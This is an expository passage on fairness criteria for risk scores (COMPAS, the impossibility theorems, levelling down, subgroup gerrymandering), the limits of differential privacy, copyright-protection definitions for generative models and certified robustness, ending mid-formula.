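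In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant (formerly Northpointe), the company behind COMPAS, flatly rejects the charge of bias after analysing the same data. It relies on predictive parity, meaning that the people a tool flags reoffend at the same rate in every group. The scores were also roughly calibrated within each race. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, report that among defendants with a score of seven, 60 per cent of white defendants and 61 per cent of black defendants reoffended. ProPublica granted that about 60 per cent of those flagged reoffended in both races, but replied that things look very different to the defendants, especially those wrongly labelled as future criminals. Castro points out in *Just Machines* that both sides were right about the underlying facts.

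*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reoffending rate in ProPublica's two-year data set was 45 per cent, when it should have been 36 per cent. This mistake affects the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why the error rates could not match

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that simple arithmetic connects the two findings. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, so predictive parity means equal PPVs. The false positive rate follows from the other three numbers:

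- The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group.
- For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. At a PPV of 0.6, that means four wrong flags for every six correct ones.
- Wrong flags therefore make up p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV of the group.
- People who don't reoffend make up 1 − p of the group. Dividing by 1 − p gives the share of them whom the tool wrongly flags.

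In one line:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Here are two invented groups with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 210 | 210 |
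| Do not reoffend | 300 | 700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 140 | 140 |
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| False positive rate | 0.47 | 0.20 |

The tool makes the same number of correct flags in both groups, and the same number of wrong flags. The false positive rates differ only because group B has more people who don't reoffend.

Lowering group A's false positive rate to 0.20 requires either missing more reoffenders or letting the PPV differ between the groups. If the PPV stays at 0.6, the tool misses 210 of group A's 300 reoffenders instead of 90. If it still catches 210 of them, it can wrongly flag only 60 people in group A. Flagged people then have a 78 per cent chance of reoffending in group A and a 60 per cent chance in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged people differently according to their group.

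In the data that Chouldechova used, which contain the mistake described above, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPVs and equal FNRs, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9, partly because COMPAS also labelled a larger share of black reoffenders "high risk". Chouldechova also found a significant gap at the higher cutoff preferred by some critics, who thought ProPublica's cutoff for "high risk" was too low.

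### The same conflict for scores

Chouldechova's identity is about yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. They consider these conditions:

- Calibration within groups: the scores are calibrated in each group separately.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
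- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can satisfy all of these fairness criteria only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. This theorem applies to any way of producing the score, including human judges' estimates of risk.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof, illustrated here with numbers. Suppose 100 people have a calibrated score of 30 per cent. For the 70 who won't reoffend, the score is 0.3 too high, which adds up to 21. For the 30 who will, it is 0.7 too low, which also adds up to 21. The two totals match at every other score too, so across a whole group the total overestimate equals the total underestimate. If half the group reoffends, the average overestimate among non-reoffenders therefore equals the average underestimate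 among reoffenders. If 30 per cent reoffend, the underestimate is spread over fewer people, so its average is 7/3 times the average overestimate. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same pair of averages. Both ratios can then hold only if both averages are zero, which means prediction is perfect.

The exception for equal base rates is of limited use because it guarantees only that some score meets all the conditions, and a score that gives everyone the base rate does so. Like the forecaster who always says 50 per cent, such a score doesn't distinguish between people who are more and less likely to have the outcome.

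### What the theorems leave open

The theorems don't rule out a score that nearly meets all the criteria. With the table's PPV of 0.6 and FNR of 0.3, base rates of 30 and 32 per cent give false positive rates of 20 and 22 per cent, a gap that few people would object to. But Kleinberg and his co-authors also prove that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. With base rates as far apart as 51 and 39 per cent, the same PPV and FNR give false positive rates of 49 and 30 per cent. A PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05 would lower these to 5 and 3 per cent, but nobody can predict reoffending that well.

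The theorems also don't establish which criterion to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that people have read too much into these results, and that the results mainly reveal conflicts between criteria that were already flawed. That seems too dismissive of the defendants' complaint in Broward County, since a person who goes to jail because of a wrong prediction is harmed whatever the formula. But the paper is right that a system can meet any one of these criteria and still be unfair.

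### Fair to each sex and each race, but not to black women

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. A classifier approves every black man and every white woman, and nobody else:

| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
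| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can satisfy demographic parity for sex and for race even if it rejects every black woman and every white man. An auditor who compares men with women, or black people with white people, would find equal approval rates. If the people who deserve approval make up the same share of all four groups, the classifier also has equal error rates for both sexes and for both races.

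Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen without anyone intending it. In their experiments, standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real data sets. A developer who checks sex and race only separately would have no reason to suspect a problem.

### Levelling down

A parity criterion requires two numbers to be equal but doesn't specify how high they should be. Demographic parity holds whether a bank approves everyone or nobody. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) warns that developers often meet such criteria by "levelling down", which means making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else.

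Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among black patients than among white ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients of each race will develop cancer, and the system flags 90 of the white patients and 70 of the black ones. The hospital first lowers the risk threshold for black patients, which raises their number to 80 but causes more false alarms. It decides that any more false alarms would be unacceptable, so it closes the remaining gap by reclassifying 10 of the 90 white patients as low risk. The system now flags 80 patients in each group, which satisfies the criterion, but the reclassification has taken follow-up care away from 10 people who will develop cancer and has not helped any black patient.

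This happens without any hospital intending it, because software usually selects the most accurate system among those that meet the criterion. Changing an uncertain prediction reduces accuracy only a little, and both groups have uncertain predictions. Raising the worse-off group a little and lowering the other a little therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-off group to the other's level.

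Mittelstadt and colleagues tested two widely used toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on examples from the toolkits' own guides. With FairLearn they enforced demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn. Each time, the rate being equalized rose for the group that had been behind and fell for the group that had been ahead. The IBM example showed the same pattern. The usual fairness report gives only the gap between the groups, so readers can't tell from it that one group's rate fell. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite an analysis of computer vision systems in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap while reducing the average share of true cases found in every group.

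Their objection doesn't apply to every loss. If a company has ten jobs to fill, hiring more people from one group means hiring fewer from another. But in a cancer screening programme, finding more cases among black patients doesn't require missing any among white patients.

Levelling down can also happen at random. Pleiss and colleagues studied how to keep a score calibrated while equalizing one kind of error. Suppose non-reoffenders have an average score of 25 per cent in one group and 20 per cent in another. If nobody can improve the first group's scores, a developer can pick half of the second group by coin toss and replace their scores with that group's base rate, say 30 per cent. The average for non-reoffenders in the second group then rises to 25 per cent, and the scores remain calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method does better than this kind of randomization,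 and they expect most practitioners to object to it, especially in medicine and criminal justice.

### Corbett-Davies and Goel's critique

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the popular fairness criteria are poor tests for discrimination and poor design goals. They begin with the simplest rule, that an algorithm must not use protected traits such as race or sex. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60 per cent of the time. A court that ignored sex would therefore detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

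They object to equal error rates because the rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how a court treats its members. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a court applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people at the margin, just above and just below the bar for detention. A false positive rate also counts people far from the bar. Two groups with the same average risk can therefore have different false positive rates under the same bar if one has more people at the extremes.

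One of their thought experiments shows how misleading this can be. Prosecutors start to pursue minor drug offences, mostly in one community, and the courts release the new defendants because they pose little risk. If this adds 400 people to group A in the earlier table, none of whom reoffends or is flagged, group A's false positive rate falls from 140 out of 300 to 140 out of 700, or 20 per cent. Its base rate, PPV and false negative rate now match group B's as well. The criteria no longer conflict, but only because the police arrested 400 more people.

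Making predictions less accurate can also help satisfy a fairness criterion. Corbett-Davies and Goel took risk estimates for violent reoffending in Broward County, grouped low-risk and high-risk black defendants together, and gave them all the average estimate. The false positive rates became equal only when the estimates for black defendants were barely better than chance, with their AUC down from 0.76 to 0.57 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Which black defendants a court then detained would depend largely on luck rather than on how dangerous they were.

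Calibration fares no better. Imagine a bank that wants to turn away black applicants without using race. It scores people only by postcode, as in redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe this scheme in words, and these numbers illustrate it:

| Postcode | Black applicants | White applicants | Default rate, both races | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
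| East | 900 | 100 | 15% | refuse |
| West | 100 | 900 | 5% | lend |

The bank lends to anyone with a risk score below 10 per cent. Its scores are calibrated for both races, because black and white applicants with the same score default equally often. It refuses 90 per cent of black applicants and 10 per cent of white ones. Suppose half the applicants of each race in the East have steady incomes, good credit histories and a true risk of 5 per cent, while the other half have a true risk of 25 per cent. The bank has then refused 450 black applicants who were as safe as its customers in the West, and it could have identified them from information it chose to ignore. Multicalibration would detect this if its groups included people with good credit histories.

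The same trick can be done by ignoring information about the favoured group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. His rule is to detain anyone whose risk is at least 30 per cent. In both groups, 20 per cent of defendants reoffend. He uses criminal records to sort black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, and detains those at 40. He scores every white defendant at 20 per cent, so he releases them all, even those with long records. His scores are calibrated and he applies the same rule to everyone. An outsider with only the scores and outcomes can't tell whether he hid information about white defendants or never had any. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had done this on purpose, but a designer could produce the same result by carelessly leaving out useful data.

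Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected traits if they help, and then apply one threshold to everyone. If society thinks it worth detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold is 25 per cent. The 2017 paper estimated the effects of departing from a single threshold in Broward County if courts detained 30 per cent of defendants. Equalising false positive rates would increase violent crime by released defendants by 7 per cent, and 14 per cent of the people in jail would be low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. But the single threshold would detain 32 per cent of the black defendants who would not commit a violent crime, compared with 14 per cent of the white defendants who would not.

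Their proposal depends on good risk estimates, and the crooked official also applied a single threshold. An auditor can't confirm from the outputs alone that a score uses the available information properly, so they have to examine how it was built. The recorded outcomes may also be wrong. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, argue that when police watch one group more closely, arrests are a biased record of crime, which also prevents anyone from measuring false positive rates properly. Corbett-Davies and Goel recognize the problem and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which seem less prone to this bias than arrests for minor drug offences.

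### Checking more groups

The obvious remedy for gerrymandering is to check combinations of traits. Kearns and colleagues propose requiring parity across a very large collection of subgroups. They can't include every possible subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of exactly those people it got wrong. They therefore limit the collection to groups that a simple rule can define from protected traits.

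To check such a requirement, an auditor has to find a subgroup that the classifier treats unusually. Kearns and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to learning a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from people's traits, which is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple kinds of rules. In practice, ordinary learning methods often solve such problems well enough. Their algorithm treats training as a game in which a Learner proposes classifiers and an Auditor looks for the subgroup with the worst violation. On data about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes, it approximately equalized false positive rates across a large class of subgroups and still made useful predictions.

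Small groups remain a problem. With yes-or-no traits, each additional trait doubles the number of combinations, so 10 traits give 1,024 subgroups and 20 give more than a million. Many of these contain few people or none. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* that fairness can't be guaranteed for all of them when data are limited. Their method covers each trait separately and every combination with enough people in the data, and it needs only one additional model to check for unfairness, however many groups there are. It did better than earlier methods on standard data sets, especially with many traits. But it guarantees nothing for combinations with too few people, and those people may be the ones a developer is most likely to overlook.

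### Minimum standards and the choice of criterion

To avoid levelling down, Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest minimum standards in place of equality. A hospital could require its system to find at least 80 per cent of cancers in every group. The system in the earlier example would meet this standard after the first step, when it finds 90 per cent of cancers in one group and 80 per cent in the other, so the hospital would have no reason to take follow-up care away from white patients. A system that flags every patient would also meet the standard, because it finds 100 per cent of cancers, so the hospital would need a limit on false alarms too. Someone would also have to decide how many missed cancers are acceptable.

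Others conclude that the right criterion depends on the decision. Castro argues that neither equal false positive rates nor calibration is necessary or sufficient for fairness, because both concern the even application of rules, and an evenly applied rule can still wrong people. Chouldechova calculates how much the choice of criterion matters when flagged people receive a harsher penalty. Suppose flagged defendants get 12 months and the rest get 2. In the table of two groups, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 6.7 months in group A and 4 months in group B. This 2.7-month gap equals the 10-month difference between the penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If flagged people instead got a place on a programme that helps them stay out of trouble, group A would be better off under the same figures.

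People find it hard to agree on the right criterion even within one setting. Buyl and De Bie cite studies in which people disagreed about what makes an algorithm fair, and in which their views depended heavily on whether the decision had gone their way. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) studies how infra-marginality affects these judgements. The other criteria can still matter after one has been chosen. Kleinberg and colleagues think it clearly crucial that a risk score be calibrated within groups, but add that it may still be important to know that the score gives higher ratings to harmless people in one group than in another.

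## What the definition of differential privacy leaves unprotected

Fairness researchers have many formal definitions, but most privacy researchers rely on one, differential privacy. It guarantees that people who see a published result learn almost the same thing whether or not the dataset included any one unit of data. A smaller value of its parameter, epsilon, makes the guarantee stronger.

The survey with answers that are true three times in four meets the definition, though it is four decades older. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the method, known as randomized response, in 1965. In one version, respondents flip a coin and answer truthfully if it lands heads. The others flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. This gives ε = log 3. A single answer reveals little, but the total can still be used to estimate how many people would truthfully say yes. If 350 of 1,000 people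 say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second coin. The other 100 came from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 20 per cent.

People trust differential privacy in large part because its guarantee remains predictable after publication. No further processing of the output can weaken the guarantee, as long as nobody goes back to the original data. The privacy losses from several releases add up, so five releases about the same people, each with ε = 0.2, together satisfy the definition with ε = 1.

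Older methods lack these properties. Under k-anonymity, every published record must match at least k − 1 others on traits such as age and postcode. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, points out that two k-anonymous releases of one dataset can together identify somebody. For example, a hospital's first release might show that a woman is one of two patients, one with asthma and one with cancer. If a second release pairs her with a different patient and shows that one of the two has cancer and the other diabetes, anyone who reads both releases knows that she has cancer.

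### Harm that does not depend on a person's own record

A medical survey shows that smokers are much more likely to get lung cancer, and an insurer who reads it raises the premium of a smoker who never took part. Differential privacy allows this, because the survey would have shown the same link with or without any one person's answers. A definition that ruled out this kind of harm would also rule out most medical research.

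In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked thirteen privacy experts such questions. The panel agreed that a measure of disclosure should cover only people whose data are in the dataset, and that objecting to accurate predictions about anyone else requires a broader ethical framework. That seems right for the lung cancer survey, but Cyffers describes a harder case. Developers could use people's conversations to train a model that predicts whether a speaker has a mental illness. If the model works, it reveals the information the developers claim to protect, whatever epsilon they chose. Cyffers calls it "privacy-washing" to advertise differential privacy for such a task.

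The guarantee also weakens as the number of records about one person grows, as it did for someone who wrote 20 messages. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) discusses systems that learn from data on people's own devices, such as fitness measurements. Many of these systems protect each measurement but not the person it describes.

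### Correlated records

One person's secret can also show up in other people's records. Bob lives in a household of ten, and a disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or nobody does. A health department publishes the number of sick people in the household, with enough random noise for ε = 1. The noise typically moves the number by about one, which obscures any one person's record but not the difference between 0 and 10. Someone who guesses that all ten are ill if the published number is above 5, and that nobody is otherwise, will be right more than 99 per cent of the time, and so learn whether Bob is ill. If Bob were ill but had refused to take part, the true count would have been 9, and the published number would have revealed his illness almost as reliably.

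In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved a "no free lunch" theorem about privacy. *Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (Machanavajjhala, 2012) summarizes the theorem as saying that nobody can guarantee privacy together with any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arise and what an attacker already knows. Intuitively, a useful result must allow people to tell some possible datasets apart. For an attacker with the right background knowledge, the difference between those datasets could be the secret somebody wants to keep, as the difference between 0 and 10 was for Bob.

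Princeton CITP's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* describes an attack on real location data from the social network Gowalla. The researchers inferred a user's location from differentially private answers by exploiting her social ties.

Defenders of differential privacy can reply that Bob and the Gowalla user are in the same position as the smoker, since their own records made little difference. This is true, so the guarantee accurately describes the risk of taking part. But someone who hears "your data are private" probably expects more than that.

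Definitions meant to protect correlated records also leave gaps. In Kifer and Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish framework, a data holder lists the secrets to protect and the ways the data might have arisen. If the list omits the way the data actually arose, the guarantee doesn't apply. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Damien Desfontaines's doctoral thesis, examines another proposed definition, under which a procedure is private if a simulator that lacks a person's record could produce nearly the same output. If every record has a duplicate, the simulator can copy the missing record from its duplicate, so publishing the entire raw dataset counts as private.

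### Secrets in other people's messages

The problem is especially bad for text, because people write about each other. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, give the example of Alice, who texts Bob about her divorce. Bob asks about custody and later tells Charlie the news. A developer who trains a language model on these messages could choose all of Alice's messages as the privacy unit, which is stricter than choosing single messages or words. Deleting everything Alice wrote would still leave Bob's messages. The developer could choose whole conversations instead, but Bob's conversation with Charlie would still mention the divorce.

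For a secret that appears in k people's data, the guarantee of differential privacy weakens from ε to kε. About 300 journalists discussed the Panama papers, leaked documents about shell companies, for a year before they published anything. If the guarantee for each journalist is ε = 1, the guarantee for a secret they all share is ε = 300, which is too weak to be useful. Brown and colleagues object to the idea that a secret becomes less sensitive as more people share it. Removing duplicates from the data doesn't solve the problem, because the journalists' emails discussed the same secret in different words.

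Ideally, the unit of protection would be the secret itself, but someone would then have to find every sentence that refers to Alice's divorce, including Bob's question about custody. Differential privacy appeals to developers partly because they can use it without doing that work.

Brown and colleagues judge privacy by contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, not as secrecy, and describes each flow by five features:

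- the sender
- the person whom the information is about
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the sender shares it

The definition of differential privacy limits how much one unit of data can affect an output, but it does not cover who receives the output or on what terms. When a patient tells a doctor about an illness during a check-up, nobody's privacy suffers. If the doctor passes the same facts to the patient's employer, the patient is still the subject, but the sender, the recipient and the terms have changed, and most people would object. Because the definition leaves out these differences, it can permit an inappropriate flow of information and forbid an appropriate one.

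Turning contextual integrity into a test is difficult. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, reviewed nine studies that tried. In their view, eight of the nine replaced appropriate information flow with something easier to measure, such as leaks of "sensitive" data or breaches of the law. They point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy.

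Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant for the public. They grant that a model trained with differential privacy is better for users than the same model trained without it, but they object to calling the result "privacy-preserving".

### How much a large epsilon permits

Even for a secret that sits entirely in one person's record, the guarantee means little if epsilon is large. Imagine an attacker who already knows every other record and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a certain woman is in the dataset. Those are odds of 1 to 99. With pure differential privacy, the published result can multiply the odds by at most e^ε:

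updated odds ≤ e^ε × earlier odds.

At ε = 1 the odds rise to at most 2.72 to 99, or a belief of 2.7 per cent. At ε = 8 they can reach 2,981 to 99, or 97 per cent.

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| log 3 | 3 | 2.9% | 75% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

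The last column also gives the share of true answers in a yes-or-no randomized response survey with that ε. At ε = 8, respondents would lie about once in 3,000 answers, which Blanco-Justicia and colleagues regard as practically no protection. They quote Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, who advised in 2011 using values such as 0.01 or 0.1, or in some cases log 2 or log 3. Machine learning researchers often settle for values just below 10, and some companies have used higher ones.

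Differential privacy adds noise, which makes models less accurate. Cyffers reports that the best image classifiers get around 90 per cent right on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, but a fully differentially private classifier with ε = 8 gets 39.2 per cent.

### Cyffers's defence of epsilon

Cyffers nevertheless thinks it is unfair to call the choice of epsilon a weakness of differential privacy. She argues that the difficulty comes from trying to measure privacy at all, and that any rigorous method would face it.

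She first cites cases where people's intuitions about privacy were wrong. Removing names from a dataset may not make it anonymous. Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and sex alone were enough to single out 87 per cent of respondents to the 1990 US census, and researchers later matched "anonymous" Netflix viewing histories to public profiles on a film website. Privacy risk is also a matter of probability, which people judge badly. Many don't see that 1 in 10 is the same as 10 in 100. Most people also can't say how accurate a classifier must be for a given job, but nobody proposes to stop measuring accuracy for that reason.

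She adds that the same ε can leave very different amounts of doubt about a person's answer. Suppose a survey asks people to pick their favourite emoji from a list of 3,790, and randomized response sometimes replaces the true answer with another emoji picked at random. With ε = log 3, the survey records a false answer 99.92 per cent of the time. Recording the truth three times in four, as in the coin-flip survey, requires an ε of about 9.3. An ε that looks recklessly high can therefore still leave a fair amount of doubt, but how much depends on what the attacker knows. With ε at 9.3, someone who has already narrowed the choice to two emoji, and sees one of them in the published data, can be almost certain that it is the true answer.

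Cyffers's strongest point is that people who hear that "no one knows how to set ε" may turn to methods that seem simpler but don't protect the data, such as checking that artificial records are not too similar to real ones. The panel of Pilgram and colleagues also advised against using similarity measures on their own. Another method that failed to protect data is InstaHide, which disguised training images. Its promoters kept advertising its privacy after researchers had shown that they could fully reconstruct the data. Privacy researchers can't be expected to break every new scheme, so Cyffers wants the burden of proof to fall on anyone who claims to protect privacy without differential privacy.

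Cyffers also thinks that the pursuit of small epsilons does harm, and cites Goodhart's law. In one common set-up, many users add noise to their own updates and send them to a server, which combines them. With 10,000 users, an epsilon of 50 for what the server sees becomes about 0.5 for someone who sees only the combined model. Both figures are correct for the same algorithm, but the smaller one assumes that users trust the server. Another way to report a small epsilon is to protect only the label, such as a diagnosis, and treat everything else about a patient as public. If the model then predicts the diagnosis well, the supposedly public facts were sensitive too. Cyffers wants reviewers to examine such assumptions more closely than the exact value of epsilon.

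Cyffers's case against the alternatives is convincing, but it doesn't help a patient whose hospital reports ε = 8. Pilgram and colleagues' panel agreed that epsilon is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to zero, and that data holders should run the same disclosure tests whether or not they use differential privacy. This is compatible with Cyffers's advice that, if epsilon is still high after careful accounting, developers may use the algorithm but should not claim full privacy guarantees.

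### What practical attacks achieve

The caps in the table describe the worst case, and attacks in practice usually fall well short of them. The standard test is a membership inference attack, which tries to work out whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the gap by assuming that the attacker knows only a list of people, half of whom were picked at random to make the dataset, rather than every other record in it.

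One standard method chooses among several options at random, favouring those that fit the data. For certain populations, setting ε = 7.5 limits an attacker who lacks full knowledge of everyone else's data to a success rate of 52.5 per cent, the same limit that ε = 0.1 sets for an attacker who has that knowledge. This extra protection shrinks as the data become more varied, because unusual people are easier to pick out, so people with rare conditions may get less of it than everyone else.

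Blanco-Justicia and colleagues tested attacks that try to tell whether an image was in a classifier's training data. They measured an attacker's advantage, the rate of correct "member" verdicts minus the rate of false ones, so guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. Differentially private training greatly reduced the advantage at every epsilon tested, including values far too large for any meaningful guarantee, but it made the models less accurate. For one model, ordinary techniques against overfitting, which stop a model from memorizing its training examples, cut the advantage from 0.64 with no protection to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 67 to 72 per cent.

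Those techniques may not be safer, because an attack shows only the minimum amount of information that leaks, and a better attack may extract more. Brown and colleagues accept that real leakage is often below the proven limit, but they expect attacks to keep improving. When epsilon is large, the evidence for privacy is that known attacks fail, which is the kind of evidence that differential privacy was supposed to replace.

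### Near access-freeness, a related definition for copyright

A company that offers a model for writing text or drawing pictures may want to promise customers that it won't reproduce copyrighted works from its training data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a definition for this, called near access-freeness. It compares the model p with a "safe" model that had no access to a given work C. In the strict version, for every prompt x, every output y and every copyrighted work C,

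p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

If the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing something very similar to C, and k = 10, then the real model's chance is at most about one in a billion. Unlike differential privacy, the definition limits only the model's outputs, so the model's weights may still encode the whole training set.

Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build such a model. The developer splits the training data in two, so that each work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For every possible output, the combined model takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities and scales the results up so they add to 1. If each model recites a different memorized poem half the time, and both write the same harmless text the rest of the time, the combined model never recites either poem, because each has probability zero under one of the models.

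*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can meet the definition and still allow verbatim copying. In one construction, the training method stores every work under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. When a prompt matches a description, the model returns the work word for word. Otherwise it behaves normally.

Suppose the two-model method combines a model that has seen a certain children's book with one that hasn't. The first recites the book with probability 1 when a user describes its themes. The second gives every possible text some tiny probability, say 2^−1000 for the book. The smaller of the two probabilities is therefore zero for every text except the book, so after scaling, the combined model recites the book every time. The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds, but only with k = 1,000 for that prompt, which is too large to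 rule out the recitation.

Cohen's other construction uses a small, fixed k. The safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, so it copies nothing. The real model stores the training data as a string of zeros and ones and answers prompt n with the nth digit. That digit has probability 1 instead of ½, a factor of 2, so the definition holds with k = 1 for every prompt. A user who asks for each digit in turn obtains the entire training set. If k is smaller, the model can only favor the correct digit slightly, and the user has to repeat each question and take the majority answer. Differential privacy prevents this because it applies to the trained model as a whole, so asking any number of questions is further processing of that model and doesn't weaken the guarantee.

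These models are contrived, but Cohen also discusses an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators. They entered a picture's original caption many times and kept the result closest to the picture, which raised the chance of a copy from 0.4 per cent to about 14 per cent. Cohen considers this strong evidence of weakness, though the experiment used a different version of the algorithm from the published one. Vyas and colleagues had written that their work could not guarantee the absence of infringement in all settings.

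Cohen's replacement protects "blameless" users. It borrows the idea of a clean room from reverse engineering, where a team builds a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. For each copyrighted work, the definition uses a hypothetical case in which the developer trained the model without that work or anything derived from it. A user is blameless at level β if, in each of these cases, they would have a probability of at most β of producing something substantially similar to a work that the model had no access to. A training method passes if every such user has a probability of at most κ of copying any copyrighted work in the real world. Under mild assumptions, this excludes models that reproduce their training data for someone who knows only the ideas in it.

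Differentially private training meets Cohen's condition if no more than one item in the training data derives from any copyrighted work. With δ = 0, the bound is

κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β,

where N is the number of copyrighted works that the data draw on. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, a user who accepts a 10 per cent risk of copying needs a β of about 3 in a billion. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious person can achieve something between one in a million and one in a billion.

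The condition on the training data is also hard to meet. Like Alice's divorce, a famous album cover turns up in many places, and a single parody alongside the original breaks the condition. Cohen thinks that developers could check tens of thousands of items, but calls it hopeless to check all the data needed to train a large model from scratch. No one can verify that a user is blameless, not even the user. Cohen therefore proposes a rule that doesn't depend on whether the user is blameless. The company would pay for copying if the copied work appears too often in its training data, which experts for both sides can examine.

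## Experiments on certified classifiers and differentially private code

Cohen invented his copying models to expose a weakness in a definition, but researchers have tested robustness certificates on classifiers that other people trained without that aim. A robustness certificate proves that a classifier's answer stays the same within a stated distance of an input. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that people read too much into these certificates. The proof limits the distance to the nearest change of answer, though papers usually describe the certified distance as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The proof doesn't show whether the answer is right, so if a classifier mislabels a picture, the certificate guarantees that it will give the same wrong label to every picture within the certified distance.

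Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and chooses the same label 75 per cent of the time. Its most likely label never changes, so every picture gets a certificate, but on a test where the ten digits appear equally often, it is right a tenth of the time.

Researchers allow for this by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which a classifier gives the right answer and has a certificate. The classifier that ignores its input would score 10 per cent. But certified accuracy is measured on a test set, whose right answers are already known. A hospital that runs a classifier on a new scan gets an answer and a radius. The staff can't tell from these whether the answer is correct or whether somebody has already tampered with the scan.

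### Two ways to produce a certificate

Randomized smoothing turns an existing classifier into a new one by voting. A computer makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and has the original classifier label them all. The most common label is the answer. If someone alters the picture slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the shares of the vote can change only by a limited amount. The answer therefore stays the same within a straight-line distance of

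r = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

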